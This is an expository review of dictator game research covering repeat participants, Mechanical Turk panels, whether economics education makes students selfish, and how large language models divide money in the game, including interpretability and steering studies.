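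The two groups disagreed more about what dictators would actually do, with significant differences in four of the five games. Experienced participants more often expected dictators to take the larger payment. But in a game where the dictator received €10 either way and could give the recipient €10 or €15, they more often expected the dictator to give €15. Experienced people apparently expect others to give less weight to equality and more to the amounts of money, including the recipient's.

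Schmidt and colleagues also asked how appropriate certain behavior would be in an experiment and in daily life. Positive numbers mean people tended to find the behavior appropriate.

| Behavior | Experiment, first-time | Experiment, experienced | Daily life, first-time | Daily life, experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considering mainly one's own well-being | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.62 | −0.45 |
| Taking advantage of others for material gain | −0.16 | 0.18 | −0.58 | −0.49 |
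| Deceiving others for material gain | −0.19 | 0.08 | −0.56 | −0.62 |

Experienced participants found exploitation and deception in an experiment significantly more acceptable than beginners did. After correction, the groups did not differ significantly in their views on daily life. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that people mostly learn different norms by attending experiments. If selfish people kept coming back while others dropped out, the experienced group should also have been more tolerant of selfishness in daily life.

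That argument depends on the ratings revealing something about the people who give them. A selfish person can know that most people disapprove of selfishness and rate accordingly, but Schmidt and colleagues rely on a well-documented tendency to project one's own views onto others, which makes the ratings a partial guide to character. The result is therefore only moderate evidence against selection. Experienced participants also rated everyday selfishness as slightly more acceptable, a difference that was marginally significant before the correction.

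The Heidelberg and Cologne results would be consistent if people learned laboratory norms within a few sessions, because Heidelberg's comparison group had attended none, while Cologne's had attended up to five. Alternatively, experienced people may see selfishness as more acceptable but still give about as much as newcomers. An experiment with groups that had attended no sessions, three sessions and thirty sessions could help distinguish these possibilities if everyone also played a dictator game for real money.

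### Who volunteers and who comes back

Only people who volunteer for experiments can become experienced participants. Psychologists have often concluded that volunteers want to help researchers or gain approval, which led some economists to suspect that laboratories attract unusually generous people. But economists pay participants according to their decisions, so they may attract people who come for the money.

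Schmidt and colleagues review the evidence on whether people who volunteer for experiments have different social preferences from others. Eckel and Grossman found differences in 2000, but four later studies found no meaningful ones. One project that found no difference used records of real donations for more than 16,000 students, so it could have detected even a small one. The wording of the invitation may matter more. Krawczyk found that advertisements emphasizing pay attracted more people, and that those people were less altruistic.

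The people who return may also differ from those who don't. Casari, Ham and Kagel found that participants who had earned more money were more likely to return, and Guillén and Veszteg found the same. Selfish dictators earn more, so they could gradually make up a larger share of the participant pool. Experienced participants might then give less than newcomers even if no individual had changed.

This selection effect and a learning effect would both lower giving among people who have attended many sessions. The 3.6-point difference in Cologne estimates their combined effect, so neither can have been very large unless something offset them. They would still be hard to separate, because researchers can't randomly assign people to attend thirty experiments over several years.

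Experienced people also tend to sign up sooner, and Benndorf and colleagues warn that early recruitment waves may contain a smaller share of beginners. If a researcher emails the whole list, then runs the ordinary dictator game in the first days and a version with a take option a week later, experienced people will fill many of the early places. The two versions will then differ in who plays as well as in the rules.

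### Workers who take thousands of surveys

Some members of online panels have even more experience. Many researchers recruit through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. By 2013, psychologists had pooled 132 academic studies from the site, with 16,408 responses from 7,498 people. The most active 10% of these people provided 41% of the responses. Workers who had taken part more often were also more likely to say they had encountered common experiments before.

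Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, analyzed records of over 100,000 studies from a company that helps researchers use Mechanical Turk. About 80,000 to 85,000 American workers were active each year between 2016 and early 2019. The most active 5.7%, fewer than 5,000 people, completed 42.2% of the tasks, about twelve times as many per person as the other workers. Someone who has completed thousands of tasks has very probably divided money with a stranger more than once.

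More than half of the American workers in any year were new, and about 4,700 joined each month. Researchers miss many of them because they commonly admit only workers who have completed at least 100 tasks and had 95% of their work approved. Robinson and colleagues found that about 35% of workers had completed fewer than 100 tasks, so this rule excludes the people most likely to be naive participants. They also concluded from their own tests that researchers can recruit inexperienced workers without getting worse data, even though the rule is meant to keep out careless workers.

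Workers could also learn about a game without playing it, through online forums where they share links to studies. Some forums discourage revealing what a study is about, and workers who do reveal something usually do so by accident.

According to *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, dictators on Mechanical Turk nevertheless gave an average of 26.7%, close to the 28.3% in Engel's meta-analysis. Repeat players may have lowered both averages, so the similarity doesn't show how much either sample would have given if all the participants had been new to the game.

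### How repeat players can create a false difference

Take Granada's averages again, rounded to 32% for first-time players and 18% for repeat players. If a share *p* of a sample has played before, the average transfer is

32(1 − *p*) + 18*p* = 32 − 14*p*

| Share who have played before | Average transfer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32.0% |
| 10% | 30.6% |
| 25% | 28.5% |
| 50% | 25.0% |
| 60% | 23.6% |
| 100% | 18.0% |

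In a laboratory that opened last year, where 10% of participants have played before, the average gift is 30.6%. In one that has run bargaining experiments for two decades, where 60% have played before, it is 23.6%. A researcher might attribute the 7-point gap to local culture.

Mixing first-time and repeat players can also hide a real difference in generosity between laboratories. If each group were 7 points more generous at the older laboratory than at the new one, both laboratories would report 30.6%.

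The share of experienced participants can also change within one laboratory. If 60% of participants in the first week have played before and only 30% in the second, average giving rises from 23.6% to 27.8%. A researcher who changed the instructions between the two weeks might wrongly attribute the increase to the new wording.

The size of the problem depends on the gap between first-time and repeat players. If that gap were only 3.6 points, the Cologne difference, the two laboratories would differ by 1.8 points. But the Cologne figure is based on attendance at any experiment, while the example is about people who have played the dictator game itself. Two laboratories whose participants had attended the same number of sessions could still differ if one specialized in auctions and the other in bargaining.

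Random assignment solves part of the problem. If a researcher randomly divides each session between two versions of the game, repeat players should be about equally common in both groups, so they would lower both averages by about the same amount and would not create a false difference. But repeat players may respond less to the change the researcher is studying. If that change raises giving by 6 points among newcomers and 2 points among repeat players, a sample with equal numbers of each will show an effect of 4 points.

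For *Using nonnaive participants can reduce effect sizes* (2015), Chandler and colleagues had people complete the same 12 psychological tasks twice, a few days, a week or a month apart. The differences between experimental conditions were markedly smaller the second time.

### Ways of handling experienced participants

University laboratories usually keep records of how many sessions each volunteer has attended. A researcher can use them to invite only beginners, or to invite equal shares of beginners and experienced people to each version of a game. Schmidt and colleagues recommend monitoring this balance while sending out invitations, because experienced people sign up early.

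Laboratory records don't cover other universities, online studies or games played in class, and a count of sessions doesn't show which games a person played. At Heidelberg, 9 of the 82 people whom the laboratory had recruited as beginners said they had taken part in an experiment before. To match each person's record with their choices, a researcher must also know who sat at which computer, which breaks the anonymity that participants expect. Schmidt and colleagues avoided this by holding separate sessions for beginners and experienced participants.

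Researchers can instead ask participants about their experience. In Cologne, people's estimates of how many experiments they had attended correlated at 0.89 with the laboratory's records, so most people remember roughly how often they have come. They may find it harder to say whether they have played a particular game, since someone who divided $10 last year may never have heard the name "dictator game". Researchers could therefore show people the task and ask whether they have made a choice like it, and in which role.

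Asking participants about their past experience before the game may make them think about what they did last time or what the study is about. Asking afterwards avoids this, but by then the researcher has already given places to people whose data they may not want. If only newcomers can take part in a paid study, some people will have a reason to lie about their experience.

Fresh control groups help when a researcher follows people over time or tries to repeat an old result. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* reports several failures to find that hurried people contribute more in a public goods game. Because Mechanical Turk workers might have become too familiar with such games, the researchers repeated the experiment with only naive participants. They still did not find the effect, which makes experience a less likely explanation for the earlier failures.

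A fresh group is useful only if it resembles the returning group in other respects, and the nineteen newcomers in Granada may not have. Beginners who answer the third email of the term may also differ from those who answered the first. It can also be hard to find enough beginners, as the shortage in Cologne suggests. Robinson and colleagues' method of limiting a study to workers with few completed tasks makes them easier to find online, but a worker who is new to Mechanical Turk may have used another site for years.

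Researchers can also change the endowment, the price of giving or the description of the recipient so that people can't repeat their previous answer, but people may still apply what they learned from it. Most of the dictators in Magdeburg became more selfish even though their games varied. In *Using nonnaive participants can reduce effect sizes*, the differences between conditions shrank most when people were in a different condition the second time, so changing the version did not restore the original results.

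An altered game also makes comparisons harder. If returning players give 20% of an endowment they had to earn, a researcher can't compare this with the 28% from ordinary games, because earning the money itself lowers giving. The researcher would also need first-time players to play the altered game.

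## Economics students

Gerlach notes that experimenters run most of their games with university students, particularly economics students. Economics students have a reputation for giving little, which people often explain by saying that studying economics makes them selfish. That explanation combines several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
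|---|---|
| Economics students give less than other students | A gap between the two groups at any time |
| They already gave less when they enrolled | A gap in the first days of the degree |
| Their courses make them give less | Giving that falls further among students taking economics than among similar students taking something else |
| They give less because they know this game | A gap that closes when both groups know the game equally well |

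If Ruth gives $1, it may be because she has always been careful with money, because she picked up a habit of calculation from her courses, because she remembers the lecture on this game, or for more than one of these reasons.

### How much less they give

Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018), in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, provide one of the most direct comparisons. They emailed all first- and second-year students at Santa Clara University in California, and 276 took part. Each divided $20 with another participant and later reported whether they had taken an economics course at the university and whether they had ever studied game theory.

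| Students | Number | Average transfer from $20 | Share of the endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had taken an economics course | 100 | $4.21 | 21% |
| Had not | 176 | $5.61 | 28% |
| Had studied game theory | 72 | $3.72 | 19% |
| Had not | 204 | $5.59 | 28% |

Both gaps are statistically significant. Students who had taken an economics course also gave less to the university's own fund than other students did (87 cents of a possible $5, against $1.70). But in the ultimatum game, where the other person can refuse the offer, they offered about as much as everyone else ($8.37 against $8.42).

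Gerlach lists three other studies in which economics students shared less in dictator games, including *Economics Education and Greed* (Wang, Malhotra and Murnighan, 2012). *Doing good with other people's money* (Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues, 2011), a charitable-giving experiment, also had results consistent with the belief that economists are more selfish. Ifcher and Zarghamee knew of only one study with the opposite result. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen left envelopes containing money in classrooms, and those left in economics classes were more likely to reach the addressee.

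The size of the gap depends on the comparison group. Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025), in *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, compared 114 business students with 104 social work students in Berlin, using data from 2010. Everyone first played an ordinary dictator game with €10. These are approximate averages, worked out from the regression, which adjusts for age and sex:

| | First term | Final term |
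|---|---|---|
| Social work students | 46% | 44% |
| Business students | 35% | 28% |

Final-term business students gave almost exactly what the average dictator gives in Engel's meta-analysis. They look stingy beside the social work students, who were unusually generous, but might have looked ordinary beside chemists or historians.

### Different ideas of fairness, or lower expectations

Economics students might give less because they have an unusual idea of what is fair. When Marwell and Ames studied contributions to a common fund in 1981, they asked participants what a fair contribution would be. Over a third of the economics graduate students refused to answer or gave answers too complex to classify. Carter and Irons later ran an ultimatum game in which whoever did better at a word game became the proposer. Frank and colleagues suggest that economics majors may have felt more entitled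 to a large share after earning the role, because they had learned a theory in which wages reflect productivity.

Gerlach tested this explanation against two others with 165 students at a British university. Each could offer another participant any part of £12. A third participant, the judge, had £7 and could pay £2 to overrule the offer and divide the £12 differently. Everyone played all three roles, and Gerlach paid seven randomly chosen groups of three.

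| | Economics (42 students) | Arts (60) | Science (63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer from £12 | £2.83 | £4.75 | £4.79 |
| Offer they expected to receive | £2.88 | £4.21 | £3.98 |
| Offer they considered fair | £5.06 | £5.27 | £5.32 |
| Mentioned fairness when explaining their offer | 48% | 67% | 59% |
| Overruled an offer they considered unfair | 16% | 48% | 60% |

The three groups had nearly the same idea of a fair offer. Economics students differed in what they expected from others, and these expectations statistically accounted for about 53% of the gap in offers. Gerlach concludes that economics students share the usual fairness norm but feel less bound by it because they don't expect others to follow it.

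The average offer across all 165 students was about £4.28, so the economics students were too pessimistic about the people they were playing with. But if each of them imagined another economics student as the proposer, their guess was almost exactly right.

The evidence that economics students care about fairness as much as other students do is weaker than it looks. They mentioned it less often than either of the other groups. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the sample was small, and the data are consistent with their odds of mentioning fairness being anywhere from about a quarter of the other students' odds to slightly higher. Naming £5 as a fair offer also costs nothing. When fairness cost money, either as a larger offer or as the £2 for overruling someone else's offer, economics students paid for it much less often.

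Their choices may also have shaped their expectations. Gerlach asked about expectations first, but the students had already read the rules, and some may have decided on a low offer before guessing that others would make one too. An offer in this game also differs from a dictator's transfer because a judge can overrule it. One student explained that his £3 offer was unfair, but not unfair enough for a judge to spend £2 on changing it. Economics students rarely overruled offers themselves, so they may have expected judges to let low offers stand.

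### Before the first lecture

The best evidence that economics students are less generous from the start comes from university donation records. In 2003 Frey and Meier used the University of Zurich's records, the same kind that Benz and Meier later matched with classroom games. Ifcher and Zarghamee summarize the result as evidence of a selection effect, with no evidence of a training effect: the economics students were less generous, but their studies didn't seem to widen the gap.

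Rose and Bauman (2009) tracked University of Washington students' donations to social programs and the economics courses they took. Economics majors were less likely to donate than other students. The courses had no detectable effect on the majors, but non-majors became less likely to donate after taking economics.

That combination is odd if economics courses simply teach selfishness, since the majors take far more of them. One explanation is that the majors had less room to change, because a student who never donates can't donate less. Another is that the majors already thought about money the way the courses teach. Ifcher and Zarghamee suggest a third, that the students who choose an economics course may be the ones most easily influenced by it. In that case the effect on non-majors would be real but wouldn't apply to students who avoid economics.

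Donation records have two advantages over experiments here. The students were responding to the university's usual request and had no reason to think a researcher was interested in their answer. And since there was no game, knowledge of the game can't explain the gap. But these donations are different from giving to an anonymous stranger. Benz and Meier found only a modest correlation between them and classroom giving, and a student might refuse because they doubt a student loan fund is a good use of their money.

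Two dictator game studies found that business or economics students were already less generous than other students when they began their courses, but the size of the gap differed. In the first week of their studies, the first-term business students in Berlin gave about 11 points less than first-term social work students. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, students beginning an economics course were only slightly less generous than students beginning a nutrition course (Girardi, 2024, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*). The economics students had usually taken some economics already, so that gap may include the effect of earlier courses.

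### A short lesson before the game

Researchers can randomly assign people to read a few pages of economics, but not to study it for three years. Ifcher and Zarghamee had 276 participants play several games, including the dictator game, then read a lesson on a computer screen, then play the same games again. Participants learned no results until the end, when the experimenters drew one task and paid everyone for it.

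Each participant read one of three lessons, chosen at random. One explained that economists assume everyone is self-interested and tries to maximize their own payment, and used this assumption to work out the best choices in the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. Another described how people behave in such experiments, for instance that proposers at a Canadian university offered about 45% of the money. The third covered how economists represent games in tables and diagrams. None discussed the dictator game.

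| Lesson | Students | Transfer before | Transfer after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested play | 87 | $4.89 | $3.10 | −$1.78 |
| How people actually play | 89 | $5.36 | $5.61 | +$0.25 |
| How economists represent games | 100 | $5.07 | $4.72 | −$0.35 |

Students who read about self-interested play cut their gifts by $1.78, but the lesson may not have caused the whole drop, because dictators often give less the second time they play. The students who read about tables and diagrams also played twice, and their gifts fell by 35 cents. Subtracting the second change from the first gives −$1.78 − (−$0.35) = −$1.43.

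Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Comparing the changes in the two groups removes any gap between them at the start and any change that both would have gone through anyway. The remaining difference is the effect of the treatment, as long as the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Random assignment makes that a safe assumption in this experiment, but it is much less safe when students choose their own courses.

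The $1.43 is about 7% of the endowment, and the true effect is probably between 2% and 12%. Ifcher and Zarghamee argue that the assumption of self-interest must be responsible, because nothing else in the lesson applies to a dictator, who has no opponent to outguess. The effect was concentrated among people who had given at least $2 to the university fund before the games. They cut their dictator gifts by $2.94 after reading about self-interested play, while those who had given nothing cut theirs by $0.71.

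The main difficulty is a possible demand effect. The lesson on self-interested play was headed "How to play games such as those you just played", and the students then played the same games again, so some may have taken it as instructions. Ifcher and Zarghamee limited the experimenter's involvement as far as they could, and they point out that students in a lecture may also read an assumption as advice because a professor states it. That makes the lesson more like a real class, but the students may still have changed their view of what the task called for without caring any less about the other person.

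The heading alone can't explain the result, since the lesson on how people actually play had the same heading and didn't lower giving.

### A term of microeconomics

*Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru et al., 2024) applied difference-in-differences to courses that students had chosen for themselves. The researchers surveyed students in four intermediate microeconomics classes in Amherst at the beginning and end of a semester, with a nutrition class as the control group. Of the 295 students enrolled, 207 completed both surveys. Girardi explains that the team chose intermediate microeconomics because it exposes undergraduates to models of self-interested people more intensively than any other course.

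Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019), in *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, slides from an earlier stage of the project, write the calculation as a regression:

*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + γ · Postₜ + β · (Econᵢ × Postₜ) + *u*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the choice of student *i* in survey *t*, and αᵢ is that student's own starting level. Post is 1 for the second survey and 0 for the first, so γ is the change shared by all students. Econ is 1 for students taking microeconomics, so β is the additional change among them, the same quantity as the −$1.43 in Santa Clara. The last term is the part of the choice that the other terms don't explain.

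The survey included a trust game and a triple dictator game with charities (King's College London, *Does studying economics make you more self-centred?*, 2024), in which the experimenters triple whatever the dictator gives. The students also guessed how other people would choose, and earned money for accurate guesses. Girardi and colleagues found no discernible effect of the courses on self-interest or on beliefs about other people's self-interest.

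A blog post with the same title as the article, *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (2023), describes how much the four courses differed. Two followed standard textbooks. One used a textbook by Bowles and Halliday, two of the four researchers, and covered experiments and models of social preferences. Another, taught online, used a textbook by Frank, whose earlier work with Gilovich and Regan helped start the debate. If models of self-interest make students selfish, the standard courses should have lowered giving most, but the estimated effects were close to zero whatever the course content.

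The blog post's main objection is that the study took place in Amherst, where the economics department is well known for teaching outside the mainstream. The department may attract students whom talk of utility maximization wouldn't sway, and even its conventional courses may present the material with more skepticism. This is a good objection, because difference-in-differences removes differences in how generous students are at the start but not in how easily a course influences them. Girardi and colleagues acknowledge other limits. One semester may be too short, or most of the change may happen in introductory courses, although an earlier study found a larger effect at the intermediate level.

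### How both results can be true

A lesson that people read in a few minutes lowered giving by 7 points, but a semester-long course apparently had no effect on giving. There are several ways to reconcile these results.

Girardi and colleagues suggest in their slides that the effects of brief exposure "might be transitory". The Santa Clara students played again within minutes of reading that economists assume self-interest, while the Amherst students answered a survey at the end of term, probably days or weeks after the relevant lecture. If a 7-point effect halved every three days, less than 1 point would remain after ten days. Ifcher and Zarghamee list the duration of the effect among the questions they couldn't answer. Inviting their participants back a week later would have shown whether it lasted that long.

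The lesson was also about the task the students were given, whereas a semester of microeconomics deals mostly with prices, firms and contracts. Students may see no connection between such a course and a request to share money with a charity.

At Santa Clara, the lesson on self-interested play lowered the gifts of students with previous training by $1.63 and those of other students by $1.93, a difference well within the range of chance. This is evidence against the idea that the Amherst students had nothing left to learn because earlier courses had already made them more selfish.

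The type of game may matter too. Amherst dictators gave to charities and the experimenters tripled their gifts, so giving increased the total payout. Economics courses teach students to notice the total. If a course made students a little more selfish and a little more concerned with the total, the two changes could cancel out in a tripled game but not in an ordinary one, where giving leaves the total unchanged.

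The two results may differ less than they seem to. The 2019 analysis included 156 economics students and only 46 others. The slides give the standard error for just one outcome, a question about immigration, where it was 0.13 standard deviations. If the error for giving was similar, and transfers varied about as much as in other studies, an estimate of zero is compatible with a true drop of up to about 6 points. The Santa Clara estimate is compatible with a true drop of 2 to 12 points, so a modest drop of 4 or 5 points would fit both experiments.

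Fading seems the most likely of these explanations and would be the easiest to test. But given the sample sizes, there may be less to explain than the headlines about either study suggest.

### Law teachers, admission cutoffs and whole degrees

Other researchers have looked for settings where students are exposed to economics by chance. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits found one at Yale Law School, which assigns new students at random to first-term teachers, some trained in economics and others in the humanities. The students then made dictator decisions in which the price of giving varied, as in Andreoni and Miller's experiment. Those taught by economists were more selfish and more willing to accept inequality if it made the total payoff larger.

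These students were all learning law, so the effect must come from how their teachers approached it. Ifcher and Zarghamee recount a similar finding by Frank and colleagues from the 1990s. An introductory microeconomics course changed students' answers to questions about honesty more when a game theorist taught it than when a specialist in Maoist economic development did. The law school provides better evidence, because the microeconomics students chose between the two teachers.

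In China, university applicants state which subjects they prefer, and admission to economics and business depends on whether their exam score reaches a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are probably much alike, but only those above it get in. *The causal impact of economics education on decision-making* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2021) compares students on either side. According to Petersen and colleagues, the comparison covered the trust, dictator and ultimatum games. Economics and business students showed no significant change in social preferences, but they were more inclined to believe that other people behave selfishly.

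That fits Gerlach's idea that the difference lies in expectations, and suggests that courses may cause the pessimism. In Amherst, however, a semester of economics did not change students' beliefs about others. The courses in China lasted much longer, and beliefs may take more than one semester to change.

If economics students in China came to expect more selfishness and still gave as much, expectations may matter less in an ordinary dictator game than in Gerlach's. A judge could overrule the offer in Gerlach's game, so proposers had a practical reason to think about what other people would tolerate. An ordinary dictator's only reason to do so is the feeling that a norm isn't binding unless others follow it.

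Two 2025 studies reached gloomier conclusions. *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?* (Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025) followed more than 900 students on a business and economics degree and compared them with a control group of similar students, using difference-in-differences. The business and economics students became less prosocial over time. Younger students changed more, and the effect varied between majors such as accounting, finance and economics.

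With more than 900 students, this study can detect much smaller changes than the Amherst one, and it covers a much longer period. But the decline it found was in students' prosocial values, which Sundemo and Löfgren link to behavior through a correlation. An earlier version, *Isolating Nature from Nurture* (Sundemo and Löfgren, 2022), describes this as a correlation between prosocial attitudes and donations to a charity in a dictator game. Students whose values decline may well donate less, but the correlation shows only that people with lower scores donate less than people with higher ones.

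Petersen and colleagues found that first-term and final-term business students in Berlin had similar values on standard questionnaires, but the final-term students gave about 7 points less in the dictator game. They attribute the difference in selfish behavior between final-term business students and first-term social work students roughly equally to selection and training.

The half that the study attributes to training is uncertain. The first-term and final-term students were different people, so the gap could also exist because generous students drop out of business degrees or because the cohorts differed from the start. Petersen and colleagues treat the similar values as evidence against this, which is reasonable but not conclusive. Their margins of error are based on a small number of recruitment sites, which can make results look far more precise than they are. With 60 first-term and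 54 final-term business students, chance would produce a 7-point gap between two identical groups roughly one time in seven if transfers vary as much as in other studies.

The Berlin students also played a three-person game. The first person had €15 and passed some of it to the student, who decided how much to pass on to a third person. When the first person passed on only €5, first-term business students gave about 3 points less than first-term social work students, and final-term business students gave about 15 points less. Petersen and colleagues conclude that training mainly affects how students react when someone else has already behaved selfishly. One game among six may stand out by chance, but the pattern resembles Gerlach's finding that economics students felt less bound by fairness when they expected others to ignore it.

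Economics courses seem unlikely to have a large effect on ordinary dictator transfers. The Chinese cutoffs and the Amherst semester provide the most direct evidence on whether courses change behavior in such games, and neither study detected a change. But the law school result and the decline in values among business and economics students point toward an effect. Reviewers have not reached a firmer conclusion. According to Petersen and colleagues, the systematic review *University students, economics education, and self-interest* (Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde, 2023) recommends that researchers test selection and training together.

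### Knowledge of the game itself

None of these researchers recorded whether economics students already knew the dictator game, had played it before, knew that a self-interested dictator gives nothing, or knew how much people usually give. Ifcher and Zarghamee came closest by asking participants whether they had ever studied game theory, but a game theory course may not cover the dictator game.

Having played before could, in principle, explain the whole gap between Santa Clara students with and without an economics course. That gap is 7 points, the same as the difference between the two laboratories in the earlier example, where 10% and 60% of participants had played before. Those shares are too extreme for first- and second-year students, but without data on who has played, we can't rule out that prior play explains part of the gap.

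Three findings suggest that knowing the game doesn't fully explain why economics students give less. Economics students in Zurich and Washington donated less than other students even when there was no game to recognize. Business students in Berlin gave less than social work students in their first week, before any lecturer could have told them about the game. And Gerlach deliberately chose a game that was probably new to everyone, yet economics students still offered less than the others, by about 16% of the money. This last finding is weaker evidence, because the first stage of Gerlach's game is a dictator's choice with a judge watching, which anyone who knew the dictator game would have recognized.

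The lessons in Santa Clara indirectly test whether students with economics training gave less because they already knew the textbook prediction. If so, reading about self-interested play should have affected them less than untrained students, who were meeting the idea for the first time. But both groups cut their gifts by similar amounts, so the lesson probably worked less by teaching students something new than by reminding them of the idea at the right moment, or by suggesting that this was the way to play. Only 43 trained and 44 untrained students read that lesson, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

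Learning how other people play seems harmless by comparison. Among students who read about actual behavior in experiments, dictator gifts rose by 25 cents, a change 60 cents higher than in the control group. The difference isn't significant, but a drop of more than about 2 points is unlikely. The lesson described other games, so the result doesn't show what would happen if people learned that the average dictator gives 28%. Someone who had planned to give nothing might then give more, and someone who had planned to give half might give less.

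Final-term business students in Berlin gave less than beginners but did not hold different values. They may have learned how such games work and otherwise stayed the same, or their courses may have changed how they behave when money is at stake. In interviews after the experiment, one business student explained, "If you have the money, you don't really have any incentive to share." That could be a memory of a lecture on the dictator game, or just how people talk after three years of business school. The newcomers in Granada had apparently taken the same year of economics and still gave almost half. This suggests that playing the game matters more than attending the lectures, but there were only nineteen newcomers.

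A proper test would recruit economics students and students from other subjects, none of whom had played or studied the game, and teach half of each group about it. The teaching could consist of the rules, the prediction and a practice round with a different recipient. If knowledge of the game produces the gap, untaught economics students should give about as much as untaught students from other subjects, and in both groups the taught students should give less than the untaught ones.

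Such a test would need about 1,600 people who have never seen the game, 400 in each of four groups, to detect that the gap between economics students and others is 7 points smaller among people with the same knowledge. Adding two questions to the end of an ordinary comparison would take almost no extra work. They would ask whether participants have made a choice like this before and what they think economists predict.

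## Language models given the dictator game

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by predicting the next word in enormous collections of writing. According to *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023), these collections include most published social science. A model has therefore almost certainly processed descriptions of the dictator game without having played it, much like Ruth, the economics student who heard about the game in a lecture.

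Researchers give the game to models for two reasons. Horton and colleagues want cheap stand-ins for people, and argue that a model trained on human writing is an implicit model of human behavior, so an economist could try out an experiment on it in minutes before paying real participants. Other researchers want to know how the models themselves behave, because people have begun to let them make decisions about money. A model that always gives half is a poor stand-in for people, who give about 28% on average, but its behavior still matters if it will be dividing real money.

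### What a transfer means when nobody is paid

Researchers typically send the model a short text saying that it has $100 and may give some of it to another player, and the model replies with a number. There is no $100 and usually no other player. When researchers report that a model gave $50, they mean that it produced the text "50".

A person in a hypothetical game can at least imagine what the money would buy. A model that "keeps" $50 gains nothing it can use, so giving the money away can't show a willingness to give something up. Economists can still fit their formulas to the models' answers, because the formulas only need choices. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) do this in *What Do LLMs Want?*, while stressing that the models don't literally want anything. The stricter definition of altruism depends on ultimate desires, so it can be applied to a model only if the model has desires.

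When a model decides on someone's behalf, real money is at stake, but the model is giving away that person's money. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used Krupka and Weber's method to ask 1,153 British people how appropriate various splits of £10 were. Some rated a person's choices, and others rated the same choices made by a model acting for that person. Both groups rated the even split most appropriate, but ratings were lower overall for the model's offers.

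### Mostly even splits

The 2023 experiments used models that are now long out of date. Brookins and DeBacker found that ChatGPT 3.5 tended toward fair splits. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023) instead assigned each model a preference, such as a dislike of inequality, and checked whether its choices in dictator games matched. Horton and colleagues did something similar, and in a 2026 revision they report that newer models follow such instructions. Without any instruction, some models chose the largest total payoff and others chose selfishly.

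In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models without assigning them a character. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each ten times. The models had $10 to divide, except in tests that varied the amount or the currency. The researchers also varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that companies place before the user's message.

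Most models usually split the money evenly. When they departed from an even split, they tended to give more than half, although a small model called Qwen was more often selfish. The Claude and DeepSeek models stayed close to 50% whatever the researchers changed. Google's Gemini model varied much more. It gave a larger share when the amount was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share, and it was far more generous when the instructions used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin" for the same currency.

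The system prompts of the DeepSeek and Grok chatbots made several other companies' models more generous. A short prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" usually made little difference. Each model converted its own written answers into figures, and the researchers discarded refusals and invalid figures, so some averages may be slightly off.

Cook and colleagues found near-even splits in most of the openly available models they tested, and estimated that the models were more averse to inequality than people are. This estimate follows largely from the even splits, because Fehr and Schmidt's linear formula assigns a high β (a strong dislike of being ahead) to anyone who gives half, including a program that always answers "half".

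### Altruism inside one model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal activity behind the answers of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it to divide $100 under system prompts that differed by one word. The model gave 46.4% when the prompt called it "a decision maker", 49.1% for "a generous decision maker", and 22.1% for "a selfish decision maker".

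The researchers calculated these figures from the model's probabilities rather than by averaging separate answers. They took the ten words or numbers the model was most likely to produce next, kept the valid amounts, and averaged them, weighting each by its probability. If a model were 60% likely to answer "50" and 40% likely to answer "0", its transfer would be recorded as $30, even though it would never give that answer.

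The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what the word "generous" changed inside the model. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into many "features", which often correspond to recognizable topics. They selected the 2,048 features that best distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one, about one in 4,000 of the total. Some promoted words such as "zero" and "minimal", and others promoted words such as "split" and "equal".

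They then ran the model with the generous prompt but set some of these features to the values they had under the selfish prompt. Changing the features most active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Changing an equal number of features chosen at random from the remaining, less relevant ones lowered it by only 0.6 points. So the selected features partly cause the transfer.

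Zhang and colleagues also combined the differences into a single adjustment that they could add to the model's activity without mentioning generosity or selfishness. This adjustment shifted choices in other games too. In a trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without the adjustment, 43.2% when pushed in the generous direction and 2.8% when pushed in the selfish direction. The adjustment had a negligible effect on three arithmetic puzzles, so it didn't simply make the model produce larger numbers.

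This is good evidence that the model doesn't handle each game separately. It is weaker evidence of altruism, because the researchers derived the adjustment from the words "generous" and "selfish". They may have found the model's internal representation of how a generous person behaves, which it would need to write a generous character in a novel.

### Sadness and giving

Some newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotions affect such models' choices the way they affect people's, mainly using the small model Qwen3-4B. They either told the model in the prompt that it felt an emotion or added a pattern associated with that emotion to its internal activity.

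Inducing sadness in the model reliably raised its giving in a one-shot dictator game, and earlier experiments had found that sad people also divide money more fairly. But when the model allocated welfare payments, the internal method raised the amounts under both sadness and anger, whereas angry people allocate less.

The emotional prompts often had extreme effects. A model told to feel mildly afraid never gambled, however good the odds. In one example, the model works out that gambling has the better expected value, then notes that the user wants it to show fear and declines. This is very close to a demand effect, since the answer depends on a guess about what the user wants. The internal method produced smaller, less reliable shifts that looked more like human ones.

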